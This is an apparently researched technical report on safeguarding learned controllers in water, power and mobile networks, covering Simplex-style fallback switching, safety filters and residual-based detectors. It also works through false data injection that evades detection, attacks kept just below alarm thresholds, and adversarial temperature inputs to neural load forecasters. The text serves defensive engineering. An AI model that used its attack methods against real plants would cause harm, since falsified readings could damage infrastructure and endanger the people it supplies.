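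The engineers prove that the fallback can keep the plant safe if it takes over in any of a certain set of states, called the recoverable region. The decision module switches to the fallback before the plant leaves that region, so the engineers don't have to prove anything about the learned controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback doesn't have to do everything the learned controller does. A fallback for the pump can ignore electricity prices if it prevents overflow and keeps the town supplied.

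The recoverable region is usually smaller than the safe one. Suppose the pump delivers 360 cubic metres an hour and the town draws 180, so the level rises 0.03 m a minute. The alarm, the switch to the fallback and the closing of the inlet valve together take ten minutes. The level rises 0.3 m in that time, so the response has to begin by

$$4 - 0.03 \times 10 = 3.7\ \text{m}$$

At 3.8 m the tank is not overflowing, but the fallback can no longer prevent an overflow. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) describes a common error in applied runtime assurance, which is to confuse the states that are currently safe with the states from which the fallback can keep the system safe.

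For more complicated plants, engineers can derive the switching rule from a barrier certificate for the fallback. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, did this for a small power grid in which a neural network controls the voltage of a solar inverter. Their fallback is a droop controller, a simple proportional rule that power engineers have long used. The certificate $h$ is positive in the region it certifies and negative in unsafe states. Before each command $u$ takes effect, the decision module estimates $h$ one step ahead and switches to the fallback if

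$$\hat h(x,u) - e(u) \le 0 \quad\text{or}\quad x \notin \mathcal{A}_r(u)$$

Here $e(u)$ is the largest possible error of the estimate. The set $\mathcal{A}_r(u)$ is the permitted range of every variable, shrunk by the most that the variable can change in one step.

Damare and colleagues report that the rule kept a detailed real-time simulation of the grid safe, even during attacks on the neural controller, without being overly conservative. The rule needs little computation. However, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that such rules become conservative if the certificate is restrictive. The module then switches to the fallback even when the fallback could still recover from much worse states, and the plant loses the benefit of the learned controller.

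### The reaction-time budget

The limit of 3.7 m assumes a perfect gauge that the monitor reads continuously. Real conditions lower it:

| Conditions | Latest level at which the response can start |
|---|---|
| Level rises 0.03 m a minute, response takes ten minutes | 3.70 m |
| One reading a minute, so the next may come too late | 3.67 m |
| Gauge noise of 2 cm as well, with a margin of three standard deviations | 3.61 m |
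| All of these, but the town draws no water and the level rises 0.06 m a minute | 3.28 m |

If the learned controller routinely fills the tank to 3.5 m, a limit of 3.28 m would trigger the fallback almost every day. A faster response would raise the limit more than a better gauge would. With a four-minute response time, the limit for the same worst case would be 3.64 m.

None of these limits works if the gauge is stuck, because the reading never reaches them. The mass balance would reveal the fault after ten minutes, but the response takes another ten. The level rises 0.6 m in those twenty minutes, so a tank whose gauge sticks at 3.5 m overflows. To prevent this, the station can keep normal levels below 3.4 m or install a separate float switch at 3.6 or 3.7 m.

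In telecom networks, the same budget shrinks to fractions of a second. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) expresses it as

$$T_{\text{decision}} + T_{\text{assurance}} + T_{\text{enforcement}} \le T_{\text{control}}$$

If a controller acts every 100 milliseconds, computes for 60 and needs 30 to put a command into effect, the safety check has 10 milliseconds. The decision module that Jäger and colleagues built for a mobile robot would fit within that limit. It took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, because they had done the slow calculations at design time. The worst-case time is the one that matters here, and the system should switch to the fallback if the check doesn't finish in time.

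### Returning to learned control

Suppose the decision module switches to the fallback at 3.7 m and back as soon as the level falls below 3.7 m. The learned controller starts filling again at once, and the module may switch between the two controllers every minute or two. This wears out pumps and valves. It can also make the plant unstable even if the plant is stable under either controller alone, because each switch may add a disturbance before the previous disturbance has died away.

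The usual remedy is a stricter condition for the return. Damare and colleagues go back to the neural controller only if the certificate's value is at least $m$ steps' worth of change:

$$h(x) \ge m\,\eta\,|\dot h(x)|$$

where $\eta$ is the length of a step. They also require every variable to be far enough from its limits to stay within them for $m$ steps. For the tank, let $h$ be the distance below 3.7 m. With the pump off and the town drawing 180 cubic metres an hour, the level falls 0.03 m a minute. With one-minute steps and $m = 10$, the learned controller regains control at 3.4 m. Damare and colleagues describe this rule as a heuristic, which is acceptable because the forward rule can take control away again at any step.

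If nobody fixes the underlying fault, the level keeps rising for ten minutes and then falling for ten. Engineers can therefore add a dwell time, a minimum period between switches. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026) requires an arbiter that decides among AI agents in a radio network to have a dwell time longer than the delay around the control loop, so that the effect of one change is visible before the next. The agents act every 5 seconds, observation takes about 1 second, and applying a change takes a median of 0.26 seconds. The researchers rounded the total up to about 7 seconds and set the dwell time at 8. Their test software will not start an arbitrated run if the dwell time is below the estimated delay.

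In a Simplex design, the dwell time should delay only the return to the learned controller. If it also delayed the switch to the fallback, a tank that reached 3.7 m during the wait would overflow. After several switches in a day, the learned controller should probably stay off until an engineer has looked at it.

### Changing a command as little as possible

A safety filter avoids switching altogether. It lets the learned controller's command $u$ pass unless the command is unsafe, and then replaces it with the nearest safe one:

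$$\min_{v}\ \lVert v-u\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\kappa)\,h(x_t)$$

With $h$ again the distance below 3.7 m and $\kappa = 0.1$, the level may rise by at most a tenth of that distance each minute. At 3.5 m it may rise 2 cm a minute, so inflow may exceed demand by 120 cubic metres an hour. If the learned controller sets the inflow to 360 cubic metres an hour while the town uses 180, the filter reduces the inflow to 300. At 3.6 m the filter would reduce it to 240. Bahi and Masrur's repair step for grid commands is the same kind of filter.

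Jäger and colleagues list several weaknesses. Near the limit, small fluctuations can turn the constraint on and off repeatedly, which makes the commands jitter and wears out actuators. The optimisation covers only the next step, so the plant may reach a state where no command is safe. If the town's pressure requires at least 260 cubic metres an hour but the tank allows only 240, the problem has no solution. For some nonlinear plants, it is also hard to guarantee that the optimisation finishes in time. A filter therefore still needs a fallback for when it finds no answer.

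Another option is to blend the two controllers, with a weight $\sigma(x)$ that grows from 0 to 1 as the plant approaches danger:

$$u = (1-\sigma(x))\,u_{\text{learned}} + \sigma(x)\,u_{\text{fallback}}$$

This gives smooth commands, but the mixture can behave in ways that neither controller would, and it is difficult to prove safe. If the learned controller commands 360 cubic metres an hour and the fallback commands zero, the mixture at $\sigma = 0.5$ is 180, exactly what the town draws. The level then stays halfway into the danger zone for as long as demand is steady.

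A monitor can also calculate every state the plant could reach in the next few minutes and intervene only if any of them is unsafe. This suits current conditions better than a fixed region does. However, each step of the calculation encloses a complicated set of states in a simpler, larger shape. The excess accumulates, so the predicted region grows too large and the monitor intervenes too early. Jäger and colleagues do most of the calculation in advance, finding recoverable regions for several fallback controllers under different conditions. The decision module then combines the relevant regions during operation. For the pump station, one fallback might slow the pump and another might close the inlet valve. According to Jäger and colleagues, their design kept a path-following robot safe while they injected faults, and it also protected a controller that had learned by imitation. Controlling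 such a robot is a much smaller problem than controlling a water network.

### When the fallback is weak or out of practice

Switching correctly does not help if the fallback is too weak to reverse what has already happened. Al-Eryani therefore requires that the fallback be able to act more strongly than the learned controller. Suppose the pump's fallback can only reduce the flow to 200 cubic metres an hour, and the town draws 120 at night. The level keeps rising, and a tank at 3.7 m overflows after about 22 minutes even though the monitor switched correctly.

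The same thing happened in one of Al-Eryani's simulations of a mobile network, in which an attacker used real devices to add genuine traffic. Every measurement was accurate, and the monitor switched to the fallback when it should have. The fallback kept the load within its limits when the attacker added up to two sessions per period, but not when the attacker added five.

Many plants also have no harmless way to stop, whereas Cao and colleagues could lock the robot's joints after an alarm. If the pump stops when the level is 3.7 m and the town keeps drawing 180 cubic metres an hour, the tank empties in about two hours, so the fallback has to control the level, not just shut off the water. A safe fallback can still be expensive. Yokogawa claimed that the learned controller at the ENEOS plant used 40 percent less steam than manual control. If so, switching back would raise steam use by about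 two-thirds for as long as the fallback lasted.

Little of this work addresses fallbacks that rarely run, although a fallback will normally run rarely if the learned controller is good. Engineers verified the fallback on the plant as it was at the time. Since then, someone may have replaced a pump, and the learned controller may have moved the plant to levels and speeds at which the fallback has never run. If the fallback is manual operation, staff also lose practice.

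Equipment can also fail unnoticed while it is idle. If the inlet valve seizes on average once in ten years and staff test it once a year, it is out of order about 5 percent of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.4 percent. Engineers can detect software faults and wrong settings by letting the fallback calculate commands in the background and checking that they are plausible. But only a real run, perhaps for an hour each month, shows that the valve closes within the budgeted time.

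### When the measurements are corrupted

A switching rule is unreliable if the measurements it uses are wrong, and attackers may have altered them. Al-Eryani asks under what conditions a monitor can evaluate the rule at all in a radio access network, the base stations that connect phones to an operator's network. A learned controller shifts traffic between cells to save energy or prevent overload. The monitor relies partly on reports from phones, so an attacker could buy a phone and use it to send false reports.

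If a tank has two level gauges, one reading 3.0 m and the other 3.9 m, and an attacker may control either one, no program can determine whether the tank is nearly full. Adding a third gauge solves this because the two good gauges agree. More generally, if an attacker controls $q$ measurement channels, the monitor must be able to calculate the state after removing any $2q$ of them. The requirement is $2q$ rather than $q$ because, when only $2q$ channels distinguish the true state from a false one, the attacker can make half of them match the false state. The correct readings on the other half then look like the attack.

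Al-Eryani proves that this condition, $2q$-sparse observability, is necessary and sufficient for a monitor to guarantee safety without interrupting the learned controller while the state is within the monitor's trigger limits. The proof assumes noise-free measurements and an instant switch. With noise, the condition remains necessary but no longer guarantees safety. The condition is not necessary if the learned controller cannot push the network into the states that an attacker could hide, as in a model with six cells but only one or two actuators.

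The monitor only has to determine which side of the safety limit the network is on, not the network's complete state. In a simulated ring of six cells, with six channels derived from phones and two counters inside the base stations, the monitor tolerated one altered channel when every cell had a load limit, two when only a single critical cell had one, and three when the limit applied to the total load.

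Trusted measurements made an even larger difference. Attackers with phones cannot write to the counters inside a base station. Three such counters alone were enough to calculate the state, so the monitor could tolerate false data on all six phone channels. Without knowing which channels to trust, a monitor reading the same nine channels would tolerate only two false ones. Two counters in neighbouring cells did better than two placed as far apart as possible, though Al-Eryani warns that the result could be reversed in another network.

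If the condition fails, several states fit the measurements, and the monitor needs a rule for dealing with them. Al-Eryani ran one attack against five monitors, with a load deviation of 1 as the safety limit:

| Monitor | Switch to fallback | Highest deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts one fitting state, which the attacker can select | Never | 52.9 |
| Ordinary least-squares estimate | Step 14 | 0.77 |
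| Switches whenever the fitting states disagree | Step 5 | 0.23 |
| Switches when any fitting state is beyond the trigger limit | Step 13 | 0.58 |
| Same rule, but with an estimate several steps old | Step 18 | 18.5 |

The least-squares monitor, which Al-Eryani describes as current practice, withstood this attack. The theorem implies that no ordinary monitor can guarantee safety without extra interruptions, not that every one fails. A monitor that switches to the fallback whenever any state consistent with the measurements is beyond the limit can't miss a dangerous state, as long as measurement errors stay within known bounds. But an attacker who can drive the network to the trigger limit can then force it into the fallback at will, and the operator may have to accept the fallback's performance for a long time.

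The attack requires an accurate model of the network. When Al-Eryani gave the attacker a model with 1 percent error, the attack left detectable traces in 92 percent of random trials. With 0.5 percent error, it did so in 76 percent. Model errors can also mislead the operator. With a model fitted to recorded data and wrong by only about 0.14 percent, the standard calculation showed that the monitor could tolerate three altered channels, when it could tolerate only one. Fitting had made unobservable states appear barely observable in the model, but real noise would still have hidden them. Al-Eryani therefore recommends counting a state as observable only if it stands out by a stated margin.

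These results come from a linear model of a small network in which the attacker always controls the same channels. Reaction time is also a problem, because a monitor that needs several readings to compute the true state recovers the state from several steps ago. This delay is why the last monitor in the table switched to the fallback two steps after the network had left the safe region.

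## Falsified sensor data and the limits of residual tests

Power-grid researchers had already found that a false state can fit the measurements as well as the true one, a problem Al-Eryani describes in mobile networks. False data injection is the deliberate alteration of measurements or other inputs to mislead an estimator, a model or an operator. False data can pass a residual test if they agree with the monitor's model or differ from it by less than the threshold.

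### Errors that leave no residual

Suppose three meters measure the same 100 MW flow, each with an error standard deviation of 1 MW. The best estimate is the average of their readings. The table shows what happens when someone adds 6 MW to one, two or all three readings, which are assumed to be otherwise exact. Three meters and one unknown leave two degrees of freedom, so the 1 percent threshold for $J$ is again 9.21.

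| Altered meters | Readings (MW) | Estimate (MW) | Residuals (MW) | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100, 100, 100 | 100 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| One | 106, 100, 100 | 102 | 4, −2, −2 | 24 |
| Two | 106, 106, 100 | 104 | 2, 2, −4 | 24 |
| Three | 106, 106, 106 | 106 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

If one meter is altered, the monitor raises an alarm and the altered meter has the largest residual. If two are altered, the monitor still raises an alarm, but the unaltered meter has the largest residual. If the program removes that meter, the other two agree on 106 MW and the alarm stops. If all three are altered to read 106 MW, the monitor raises no alarm at any threshold, because a real flow of 106 MW would produce the same readings.

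Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that the same thing can happen in a whole grid. In the linear model $y = Hx + e$, a change $c$ in the state $x$ would change the readings by $Hc$. If the readings change by $Hc$ although the state has not changed, the estimate moves by exactly $c$, and the residual stays the same:

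$$(y + Hc) - H(\hat x + c) = y - H\hat x$$

The result assumes that the attacker knows $H$, which depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties, and can alter the relevant readings, either at the meters or before they reach the estimator. Liu and colleagues simulated standard test grids with 9 to 300 nodes. In the largest, which had 1,122 meters, an attacker could in most cases introduce a chosen error in one state variable by falsifying the readings from only 10 meters. So few are needed because the voltage angle at one node directly affects only nearby meters, so the other 1,112 readings contain no evidence of the error.

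In a longer version under the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) explain why these conditions are hard to meet. Maintenance and outages often change the grid's configuration, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many meters are in physically protected substations. Experienced operators may also notice problems that the software does not detect. *Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid* (2016) also describes such an attack as generally requiring a high level of coordination, but notes that the structure of some grids reduces the number of meters involved.

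The original proof covers only the linearised "DC" model of a grid. Liu and colleagues thought the effect on large grids might be limited, because the linear model is less accurate there. However, a more accurate model doesn't remove the problem. In *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, Xiao and Weng (2026) find the same limit in the full nonlinear alternating-current model, where false readings that satisfy the power-flow equations can be indistinguishable from normal ones. They conclude that operators need defences beyond consistency tests.

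### Which sensors to protect

If nobody can alter certain meters, an undetectable error must leave their readings unchanged. Let $H_P$ contain the rows of $H$ that belong to the protected meters. Every undetectable error then has to satisfy

$$H_P\,c = 0$$

If the protected meters are sufficient to determine the whole state, the only solution is $c = 0$, and undetectable errors are impossible.

The small substation from the earlier example shows why it matters which meters are protected. Its unknowns are the flows on lines A and B, and two of its four meters, the incoming ones, both measure the sum of those flows. Protecting one incoming meter rules out a hidden error in the total but not in how the total divides between the lines. Protecting the other incoming meter as well adds nothing, because it measures the same sum. Protecting one incoming meter and the meter on line A rules out every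 hidden error.

Full protection is expensive. The 300-node test grid has about 300 unknown voltage angles, so at least that many of its 1,122 meters, more than a quarter, must be protected. An operator with a smaller budget can protect the meters that determine the most important quantities, such as the flow on a line close to its limit. Al-Eryani's trusted counters are based on the same idea.

Protection also has to cover the path from the sensor to the monitor. If two level gauges share a cable and a network switch, the second gauge helps if the first one breaks, but not against someone who controls the network switch. The tank's float switch is a better safeguard if its own wire runs straight to the inlet valve. Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues (2021) caution in *Grounds for Suspicion* that adding sensors to an existing plant is often hard and expensive.

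### How large a hidden bias can become

An attacker who cannot make the readings fully consistent may still keep the disagreement below the alarm threshold. Murguia and Ruths calculate how much damage this can do to a Kalman filter's estimate. They assume an attacker who knows the plant model, the filter and the test, sees every measurement and can alter every sensor. Few real attackers could do all this, so the result is a worst case.

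If the plant is stable and the chi-squared test, with threshold $\alpha$, never raises an alarm, the part of the estimation error caused by false data eventually stays below

$$\bar\gamma_{\chi^2} = \sqrt{\alpha}\;\frac{g\,\lVert L\Sigma^{1/2}\rVert}{1-\lVert F\rVert_*}$$

The factor $L\Sigma^{1/2}$ converts a residual, measured in its normal spreads, into a correction of the estimate. The denominator accounts for what remains of earlier corrections, since a stable plant gradually forgets them. The constant $g$ depends on the choice of the matrix norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$. For CUSUM the bound is the same except that the bias $b$ replaces the threshold:

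$$\bar\gamma_{\text{CUSUM}} = \sqrt{b}\;\frac{g\,\lVert L\Sigma^{1/2}\rVert}{1-\lVert F\rVert_*}, \qquad \frac{\bar\gamma_{\chi^2}}{\bar\gamma_{\text{CUSUM}}} = \sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{b}}$$

CUSUM's bound is tighter because the test accumulates deviations over time. Under the chi-squared test, $z$ can equal $\alpha$ at every step. Under CUSUM, false data can push the sum up to its threshold $\tau$ once, but after that $z$ can average no more than $b$, or the sum would cross the threshold. The effect of the first push fades in a stable plant, so $\tau$ doesn't appear in the long-run bound. CUSUM is also harder to exploit, because an attacker must know the current sum to use the full allowance without raising an alarm, and that sum depends on all the readings since the last reset and is never sent over the network.

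For a plant with two sensors, $b$ can be just above 2. With the chi-squared thresholds calculated earlier for false-alarm rates of 10 and 1 percent, the ratio is

$$\sqrt{4.60/2} = 1.52 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sqrt{9.21/2} = 2.15$$

Murguia and Ruths state that the chi-squared bound is at least twice as large over this whole range, but that is true only near the 1 percent end. They also say the two bounds would be equal at a false-alarm rate of 63 percent, but with $\alpha = 2$ the formula gives $e^{-1}$, or 37 percent, and 63 percent is the share of tests *without* an alarm. Either false-alarm rate would be far too high to use.

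The ratio grows as operators demand fewer false alarms. At one test a minute, a 1 percent rate means 14 false alarms a day. Reducing this to about one a week requires a rate of 1 in 10,000, which raises $\alpha$ to 18.4 and the ratio to 3.0. CUSUM achieves the lower rate with a higher $\tau$, which leaves its long-run bound unchanged. A cautious choice of $b$ reduces this advantage. In the reactor simulation, with three sensors, $b = 6$ and a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, the ratio was only 1.28.

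### Why some plants have no bound

Both bounds require every eigenvalue of $F$ to be smaller than 1 in magnitude, so that old errors die out. If any eigenvalue is larger than 1 in magnitude, a small error in the estimate grows by itself, and no bound exists. If the largest magnitude is exactly 1, the error may or may not grow without limit.

The invented tank is in this last group, because $F = 1$. An error in the estimated level persists, just as water stays in the tank until something removes it. With the filter described earlier, $L\Sigma^{1/2}$ is 0.5 cm, so a chi-squared limit of three standard deviations lets false readings shift the estimate by up to 1.5 cm a minute, or 1 m in 67 minutes. The CUSUM with $b = 2$ and $\tau = 20$ allows a single shift of about 2.3 cm and then 0.7 cm a minute, so the error takes about 140 minutes to reach 1 m. The CUSUM also raises far fewer false alarms,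 but it only slows the drift.

The ten-minute mass balance adds some protection. A drift of 1.5 cm a minute produces a discrepancy of 15 cm, which is 3.4 times the spread expected from 5 percent flow-meter errors and would probably raise an alarm. A drift of 0.7 cm a minute produces a discrepancy of only 1.6 times the spread and would usually pass. A sensor that occasionally confirms the true level protects better than either test because it resets the accumulated error to zero.

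### Measuring a detector by the damage it permits

In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) turned this reasoning into a general measure. They point out that the usual measure, the share of attacks detected, is useless against an attacker who knows the threshold and always stays below it, because the share is then zero for every detector. They instead plot the largest deviation that undetected false data can cause per unit of time against the expected time between false alarms. A better detector permits a smaller deviation for the same expected time between false alarms.

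Their first experiment, on the water-treatment testbed that produced the SWaT recording, shows why the distinction matters. In one stage, a pump doses acid to keep the water's pH near 7, and a pH below 5 would damage filter membranes and pipes. The researchers modelled the stage with a simple linear equation and launched several attacks. A test with memory detected all of them, including a falsified pump status that a test without memory missed, so it would have had a perfect score by conventional measures.

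They then assumed an attacker who adapts to the detector. When the detector used a more detailed linear model, the attacker could bring the pH below 5 in less than three minutes without triggering an alarm. With their best nonlinear model, this took more than five minutes. No model prevented it indefinitely. A high detection rate on recorded attacks, such as those in SWaT, therefore doesn't show how a detector would perform against someone who has studied it.

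They compared tests with and without memory in three settings:

- **A tank in the testbed.** The controller closes the inlet at 0.8 m, and the tank overflows at 1.1 m, so a hidden error of more than 0.3 m spills water. The researchers ran 20 undetected attacks that averaged 40 minutes. Without memory, the test prevented a spill only at thresholds so low that false alarms were very frequent. With CUSUM, a threshold that gave 170 minutes between false alarms was enough.
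- **A large US water utility.** The researchers recorded more than 200 GB of network traffic from a system with over 100 controllers, and calculated how far false data could have moved the recorded signals over ten minutes. Without memory, the permitted deviation kept growing with the threshold. With CUSUM, it levelled off.
- **A simulated power grid.** Here the false data affected the commands that regulate the grid's frequency. CUSUM again permitted smaller deviations, except at settings that gave a false alarm every two or three seconds.

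Urbina and colleagues surveyed earlier schemes and found that most used tests without memory. They concluded that many of the schemes do not limit what a careful attacker can do, and that this had gone unnoticed because there was no common measure. None of the earlier work had combined simulations, a physical testbed and data from a real plant.

The ranking of the two kinds of test is convincing because it is the same in all three settings and matches Murguia and Ruths's formula. The absolute figures are less useful. An interval of 170 minutes means more than eight false alarms a day, and the researchers estimated it from only eight hours of normal operation, which would contain about three alarms. The curves for the utility stop at about 17 minutes between false alarms, and those for the power grid at only a few minutes. Control rooms would not accept false alarms this often. The advantage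 of a test with memory should be larger at longer intervals, because a test without memory needs a higher and higher threshold.

### Better models and better controllers

The choice of model mattered as much as the choice of test. In the grid simulation, detectors that predicted the frequency from both its past values and the control commands permitted deviations about ten times smaller than detectors that used past values alone. At the water utility, a model trained on two closely correlated signals permitted smaller deviations than a model of one signal, as long as the attacker controlled only one of them. Such correlations are easy to find, since the researchers extracted thousands of correlated pairs from the recorded traffic. But a correlation found in a few days of data may not hold after operators change how they run the plant, which would cause false alarms.

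Urbina and colleagues also found that the controller itself can limit the damage. When someone falsified the command to the simulated generators, a proportional controller, which reacts only to the present error, let a large frequency error persist. A controller with an integral term, which adds up past errors, kept increasing its correction until the frequency returned to 60 Hz. The frequency could still deviate widely before then, and a sudden deviation of more than 0.5 Hz can damage equipment. An integral term gave no lasting protection against false sensor readings, because the controller then corrects towards the wrong value. Using several such controllers on one grid can also make the grid unstable. A learned controller may have nothing equivalent to an integral term unless its designers add one, so engineers who replace a conventional controller should check whether they are removing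 this protection.

Falsified commands are harder to conceal than falsified readings because the attacker has to predict how the plant will respond, instead of directly choosing what the monitor receives. In a grid, that response depends on how much power millions of customers use. However, an attacker who controls every sensor and every actuator can drive the plant to any state it can reach while reporting the expected readings, and the residuals will show only noise.

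### A secret signal in the command

Watermarking tests whether the readings respond to the plant at all. The controller adds a small, secret random signal to its commands. Genuine readings contain a trace of this signal, which old or invented readings lack. Watermarking could therefore expose replayed data on a steady plant, which no detector in Blakely's comparison caught.

Suppose the tank's controller randomly raises or lowers the inflow by 12 cubic metres an hour for ten minutes at a time. Each change moves the level by 2 cm. Gauge noise and unmetered flows give the ten-minute change in level a spread of about 3.2 cm, so a single response can't show whether the readings are genuine. It takes about 24 responses, or four hours, to separate genuine readings from ones unrelated to the inflow changes by three standard deviations. Doubling the size of the changes cuts this to about an hour,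 but it disturbs the flow by 24 cubic metres an hour, or 13 percent of the town's normal demand.

Azzam and colleagues warn that this trade-off between a detectable signal and good control may be unacceptable in safety-critical plants. The test also misses a slow bias added to genuine readings, because the bias leaves the trace of the signal intact. The signal gives no protection if the attacker can read the commands or the pump's flow meter, as Murguia and Ruths's worst-case attacker could. Moving target defence, which changes the plant's own settings from time to time, also depends on keeping the changes secret.

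### Tests of whether residuals still look random

In normal operation, a well-tuned filter's residuals scatter evenly around zero in no particular order. False data that stay just below a threshold often lack this randomness. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (Bonczek, Gao and Bezzo, 2020) uses two standard tests to check for randomness in a sliding window of recent residuals.

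The Wilcoxon signed-rank test detects residuals that are distributed lopsidedly around zero. It ranks them by absolute size, then sums the ranks of the positive and negative residuals separately. For 100 residuals the ranks total 5,050, so each sum should be near 2,525 if the distribution is symmetric. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the monitor raises an alarm if the smaller sum is below about 1,955.

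The runs test detects residuals in an unusual order by counting runs, which are stretches in which the residuals keep rising or keep falling. A random sequence of 100 residuals has about 66 runs, and fewer than 58 or more than 73 would trigger an alarm. A repeating pattern of three rises and one fall has only about 50 runs, so it would trigger the alarm.

In simulations of a small ground vehicle, Bonczek and colleagues tuned these tests and two conventional ones to a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. The table shows how often each test raised an alarm.

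| Condition | Signed-rank test | Runs test | Limit on single residuals | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No false data | 3.9% | 4.9% | 5.2% | 3.4% |
| One-sided bias | 99.8% | 5.1% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| Repeating pattern | 3.8% | 100% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The researchers designed both kinds of false data to evade the conventional tests, so the table shows that the new tests can detect data the conventional ones miss, but not how often they would in practice. Their CUSUM also adds up absolute residuals. One that keeps the sign, like the load forecaster's, would probably have detected the one-sided bias. In an experiment with a real vehicle, the randomness tests responded to a falsified heading, but the vehicle still entered the forbidden area because nothing acted on the alarm.

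The tests also limit an attacker who knows about them. Positive and negative ranks must roughly balance, so the attacker can keep only some of the residuals at the threshold. The maximum share approaches 29.3 percent for very long windows and is 37 percent with 100 residuals and a 5 percent false-alarm rate. For the tank with a chi-squared limit, the 37 percent cap would slow the hidden drift from 1.5 to about 0.55 cm a minute, so a 1 m error would take three hours to build up instead of 67 minutes.

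A window of 100 readings delays detection. At one reading a minute, it takes 100 minutes to fill, which is as long as the tank needs to rise from 3 m to overflowing at 1 cm a minute. Shorter windows react sooner but miss fainter patterns. Errors that don't come from falsified data also set off these tests. If the tank's inflow meter reads 5 percent high, the signed-rank test would almost always flag the constant offset in the residuals. Load-forecast errors that carry over from hour to hour would cause false alarms in both tests.

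*Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (Bonczek and Bezzo, 2020) describes a version that suits small devices because it stores no past residuals. It adds 1 to a counter when $z$ is above a reference value and subtracts 1 when $z$ is below it, but the counter never falls below zero. It raises an alarm when the counter reaches a threshold. A second counter detects values that are too low. If the reference is the median of $z$ and the threshold is 40, the first counter gives a false alarm about every 1,640 readings. It would detect a $z$ held just under the chi-squared limit within 40 readings. However, the test ignores the direction of the error, and a $z$ that alternates around the median would not trigger it.

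### Warnings based on distance from danger

Even if no test can rule out a hidden bias, a monitor can calculate whether one could cause harm. In an example from Azzam and colleagues, the reported level of a chemical reactor slowly diverges from the true level. The reactor overflows 34 hours after the false data begin, and the chi-squared test raises no alarm before then. A monitor that used the reported level to measure the distance to overflow would not help, because the reported level looks safe.

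One method calculates all the states the plant could be in, given its physics and the largest deviation that the detector would miss. It does most of this calculation in advance to save time during operation. It then produces a suspicion score, which rises when undetected false data could push the plant into an unsafe state and when little time would be left before that happened. When the score passes a low threshold, the system might start saving detailed controller records that an accident could otherwise destroy. Passing a higher threshold could justify safety measures. In simulations of the Tennessee Eastman process, the warnings came well before the damage.

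The score can rise without any attack. Azzam and colleagues compare a rise to a failed login attempt, which is suspicious but not proof of an attack. A plant that normally runs close to its limits would often produce such warnings. Setting up the system also takes considerable expert work, and its calculations depend on an accurate plant model.

Even without the full method, an operator can use the calculation to decide how often to check a sensor independently. If a trusted reading confirms that the tank is at 3 m, and the fallback must take over by 3.7 m, a hidden error must not exceed 70 cm. The error could reach that size in as little as 47 minutes with the chi-squared limit, or a little over an hour and a half with the CUSUM, so the next trusted reading has to come within the time for whichever test is in use.

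## Manipulated inputs to forecasters and learned detectors

A residual test can expose falsified meter readings that disagree with other readings taken at the same moment. The operator can't check a load forecaster's weather inputs this way, because today's measurements don't determine tomorrow's temperature. The temperature forecast also often comes from an outside company whose computers the operator doesn't control.

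### How a small change becomes a large error

On a hot afternoon, each extra degree Fahrenheit adds about 125 MW to the invented region's load. Suppose its forecaster reads temperatures from two weather stations and responds to changes in them as follows, in megawatts:

$$\Delta f = 225\,\Delta x_1 - 100\,\Delta x_2$$

The negative weight looks wrong, but training can easily produce it, because the two stations nearly always warm and cool together. When both rise by 1 °F, the forecast rises by 125 MW, as it should. A model with a weight of 62.5 for each station would be about as accurate on past data, so an accuracy test would hardly distinguish the two. They differ only when the stations move apart:

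| Change in the two temperatures | Weights 225 and −100 | Weights 62.5 and 62.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both 4 °F higher | +500 MW | +500 MW |
| First 4 °F higher, second 4 °F lower | +1,300 MW | 0 MW |

If the true forecast temperature is 86 °F at both stations, the second row means inputs of 90 and 82 °F. Both are ordinary July temperatures, so a range check raises no alarm. The Mahalanobis distance does detect the change, because with the spreads and correlation used earlier, $D^2$ is 12.3, above the threshold of 9.21. But if the false changes are only 1.5 °F each, $D^2$ is 1.7, well below the threshold, and the forecast still moves by almost 490 MW, nearly five times its normal standard deviation.

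Real forecasters use temperatures for several cities and many hours, which makes the problem worse. If no input changes by more than $\epsilon$, and $w_i$ is the response to input $i$, a linear forecast can change by at most

$$|\Delta f| \le \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

Suppose a forecast has 100 inputs, each of which moves it by 5 MW per °F, some up and some down. Independent random errors of 1 °F mostly cancel and give the forecast a spread of 50 MW. Errors of the same size, chosen so that they all move the forecast in the same direction, shift it by 500 MW, but ordinary testing shows only the 50 MW spread.

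A neural network effectively applies different weights to every input, so it may be much more sensitive to changes in its input on some days than on others. Some forecasters also use their prediction for one hour as an input for the next, which carries any error forward.

### False temperatures in a Swiss test

Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) measured this effect in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, using three kinds of neural network trained on hourly Swiss load and day-ahead weather forecasts for cities such as Zurich and Basel. The simulated attacker could change each temperature by at most 4 °F and knew the type of network but not its fitted parameters. In one version the attacker had a copy of the training data, and in the other could submit inputs to the forecaster and see the resulting forecasts, which is conceivable where a company sells forecasts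 as a service. The figures are mean absolute percentage errors.

| Network | Correct temperatures | Attacker with training data | Attacker who can query the forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 1.68 | 12.72 | 13.09 |
| Recurrent | 1.58 | 9.82 | 11.68 |
| Long short-term memory (LSTM) | 1.51 | 9.04 | 11.87 |

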